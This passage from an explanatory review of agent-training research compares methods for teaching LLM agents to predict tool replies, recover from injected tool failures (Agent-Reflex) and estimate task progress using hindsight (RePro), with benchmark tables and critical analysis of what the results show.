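| QwenClawBench (everyday digital work) | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 (software tools) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

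The prediction training didn't cover the domains of the last three benchmarks, so the model didn't simply memorise how those environments respond. But the team compared the trained model only with the same model before training. They didn't test reinforcement learning on other reasoning problems, which might also have helped, or any form of reflection training.

#### Does the trained model simulate results before acting?

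The team searched the model's reasoning on Terminal-Bench for explicit predictions of the next reply and compared them with what happened. The model already made predictions before this training, and the training raised the share that were correct from 69.9% to 78.3%. These figures don't show whether the model made predictions more often after training, or how often a prediction changed its action.

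One example does show such a change. The agent had to set up a mail server so that messages to a mailing list's sign-up address would reach Mailman, a program that manages mailing lists. Postfix, the server software, has one setting that lists the recipients it accepts and another that specifies where to route their mail. Both versions of the model added a route to Mailman, but Postfix rejected the message each time because it didn't recognise the recipient.

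Before training, the model predicted that Postfix would choose the route before checking the recipient, and that the new route would therefore be enough. It kept switching between routing settings, never changed the list of accepted recipients, and ran out of time. The trained model correctly predicted that Postfix would check the recipient and reject the message before choosing the route. It added the mailing list's addresses to the accepted recipients, and all the tests passed.

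This is lookahead, since the prediction ruled out a useless action before the agent took it. The prediction also explained an error that both versions had already seen. A prediction check would have added little here, because the rejection was explicit. The untrained model couldn't work out a fix from the error because it lacked a correct account of how Postfix works.

A world model can also supply failures for another agent to practise on. The Qwen Team trained a separate 35-billion-parameter agent on software tools simulated by its largest model. Training with ordinary simulated replies raised the agent's score on MCPMark, a set of 127 multi-step tool tasks, from 21.5% to 24.6%. Training with a simulator instructed to introduce difficulties, such as errors and incomplete results, raised it to 33.8%.

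### Agent-Reflex: recovery rules from matched runs

In October 2026, Dong and colleagues introduced Agent-Reflex, a training method centred on tool failures. They collected 24,510 real error replies from software tools and sorted them into eight types, such as unavailable servers, missing permissions and timeouts. They built 557 practice environments, each with a database, working tools and a program that checks whether a task succeeded. During practice, each tool reply had a 20% chance of being replaced by one of these failures.

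Training the agent took three steps:

1. Nine models attempted the same tasks under these conditions. An analysing model compared successful and failed runs of the same task and wrote 1,170 recovery rules.
2. Qwen3 8B continued failed runs from just before the first mistake, or restarted them, with the relevant rule in its prompt. In other runs, a simulated user turned the rule into a correction. The researchers kept the runs that the verifier accepted, deleted the rules from the prompts, and trained the model on the result.
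3. The model practised further through reinforcement learning, with failures injected into a quarter of its runs. A copy that could read the rules scored each word the model had written, and training favoured the words that the copy found more likely.

After training, the agent doesn't need the rules in its prompt. One rule for a hotel-booking service is to treat a payment link as the start of a booking, not as proof of payment. This addresses false successes in which a tool accepts a request but nobody completes it. However, some of the practice runs restart before the mistake has any effect, so they may teach the model to avoid errors more than to notice them.

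#### Where Reflexion fell below its base model

All the agents below use Qwen3 8B. ExpeL stores lessons from many tasks and retrieves similar past runs. EnvACE trains one model to produce both tool calls and the replies they would receive. EnvScaler trains a model in many artificial environments without a special method for reflection. VitaBench covers deliveries, in-store services and travel bookings.

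| Agent | VitaBench | Tau2-bench | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11.4 | 26.2 | 40.2 |
| Reflexion | 6.8 | 34.5 | 44.7 |
| ExpeL | 7.3 | 33.6 | 37.9 |
| EnvACE | 16.0 | 36.7 | 43.7 |
| EnvScaler | 15.8 | 37.9 | 50.9 |
| Agent-Reflex | 17.5 | 62.1 | 58.6 |

On VitaBench, which has the longest tasks, Reflexion and ExpeL both did worse than the base model. Dong and colleagues attribute this to untrained critiques, which they say rarely contradict a tool reply that looks normal but is wrong. Their results only partly fit this explanation. On another benchmark, which adds problems to VitaBench's tasks, Reflexion scored higher than the base model when tool replies were faulty (7.8 against 3.3) but lower when users were unclear or contradictory (0.2 against 5.5).

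About three quarters of Reflexion's shortfall against the base model on the original VitaBench came from in-store tasks, where it scored 11.0 and the base model scored 24.8. Reflexion beat the base model on the other four benchmarks. The result therefore suggests that critiques from a small model can hurt performance on long tasks, but it doesn't show that Reflexion is generally harmful.

Agent-Reflex has the highest average score, but practice in varied environments may account for much of its gain. EnvScaler alone gained 10.7 points over the base model, compared with 18.4 for Agent-Reflex, which reuses EnvScaler's tasks for reinforcement learning. Of the systems compared here, EnvACE comes closest to being trained to predict, but it learned from different data than Agent-Reflex did, so we can't tell from its lower score which habit is more useful.

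With faulty tools and difficult users, the injected problems threw Agent-Reflex off course in 28.5% of runs, compared with 44.8% for EnvScaler and 56.1% for the base model. This mainly shows that the trained agent is harder to mislead, although Dong and colleagues describe the improvement as repair. The measure does not count recovery after an agent goes off course. Some of Agent-Reflex's largest advantages came with misleading or incomplete replies, which produce no error message.

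### Learning to judge progress from finished attempts

An agent that misjudges its progress in a task may stop too early or continue with a hopeless plan. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (June 2026), Ma, Zheng and colleagues first tried to fix this with prompts on WebShop. Asking the agent to estimate its progress before each action lowered DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's success rate from 57.4% to 53.5% and GPT-5.1's from 42.8% to 36.3%.

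The estimates worked better when the agent could read examples from finished attempts, in which the same model had judged its progress after learning the outcome. Success then rose to 59.6% and 47.3%. When the examples instead contained random progress figures and invented reasons, success still reached 57.8% and 45.3%, so for GPT-5.1 more than half of the gain didn't depend on accurate judgements.

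The training method, RePro, builds on this use of hindsight. At each step the agent writes an estimate $\tilde{p}_t$ of the share of the task it has completed. After the attempt, it learns the outcome, rereads the whole trajectory and writes a revised estimate $p_t$ for every step. Training rewards the agent for finishing the task, for bringing $\tilde{p}_t$ close to $p_t$, and for making progress. The progress reward is

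$$\beta(p_{t+1} - p_t), \qquad \beta = 0.1.$$

Over an attempt of $T$ steps, these rewards sum to $\beta(p_T - p_1)$, which can't exceed 0.1, so the agent can't earn more by adding pointless steps. The rewards mainly direct credit to the steps after which the task looked closer to completion.

The comparison agent below also estimated its progress during training, but without the revised estimates or the extra rewards. The figures are average success rates over ten evaluations late in training.

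| Model and task | Comparison agent | RePro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, WebShop | 67.2% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, WebShop | 68.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, WebShop | 74.7% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, ALFWorld | 78.5% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ALFWorld | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, Sokoban | 74.1% | 81.6% |

Before reinforcement learning, the agents trained briefly on examples written by a stronger model. Those examples explain only part of the gain, since keeping them but removing the hindsight rewards lowered the best WebShop scores by 4.7 to 6.6 points. On ALFWorld with the 7B model, however, just penalising badly formatted progress estimates worked as well as RePro, at 97.8%.

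The evidence that the agent became better at recognising failure is weaker. On WebShop with the 3B model, RePro's estimates were on average 31.6 points higher in successful attempts than in failed ones, while the comparison agent's differed by 1.1 points. But the RePro figure uses estimates that the model revised after learning the outcome, whereas the comparison agent made its estimates while it was still working.

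The trained agent still made some mistakes. In one attempt, it recognised that no product met the request but found no way to recover. In another, it mistook a Henley T-shirt for a dress shirt, estimated its progress at 100% and bought the wrong item.

### What training fixes and what remains untested

Training reduces these weaknesses but does not remove them. The Qwen model still got more than a fifth of its explicit predictions wrong, and faulty tools or difficult users still caused Agent-Reflex to fail in more than a quarter of runs.

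After reflection training, an agent can also work without an outside signal, but developers still need one for the practice tasks. Explanation training uses an expert's choices, Agent-Reflex uses programs that verify success, and RePro uses the outcome of each attempt. Learning to predict replies needs only records of what happened, which are easier to collect for tasks that nobody can score reliably.

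Training agents to check their predictions has had the least testing. Zhang and colleagues and the Qwen Team trained models to predict results, but neither group trained an agent to treat a mismatch as a warning. InfiGUIAgent learned to do both, but no comparison isolates the effect.

For a direct test, researchers would train separate versions of one model on the same set of recorded attempts: one to predict replies, one to repair failed attempts, one to do both, and one to compare predictions with real replies. Another version would get the same amount of unrelated training. They would then run each version with and without Reflexion's extra trials. They would also need to count noticed mistakes, successful repairs and false alarms, since a higher success rate may only mean that the agent makes fewer mistakes in the first place.

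Most of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the test should include much larger ones. The largest models Zhang and colleagues trained had 70 billion and 72 billion parameters. On WebArena-Lite's 165 tasks, prediction training raised the 70-billion model's success rate from 13.3% to 16.4% and the 72-billion model's from 12.7% to 17.6%. Explanation training raised them to 15.2% and 15.8%. The two methods differ by only two or three tasks per model, too few to show which habit is more useful for a large model to learn.
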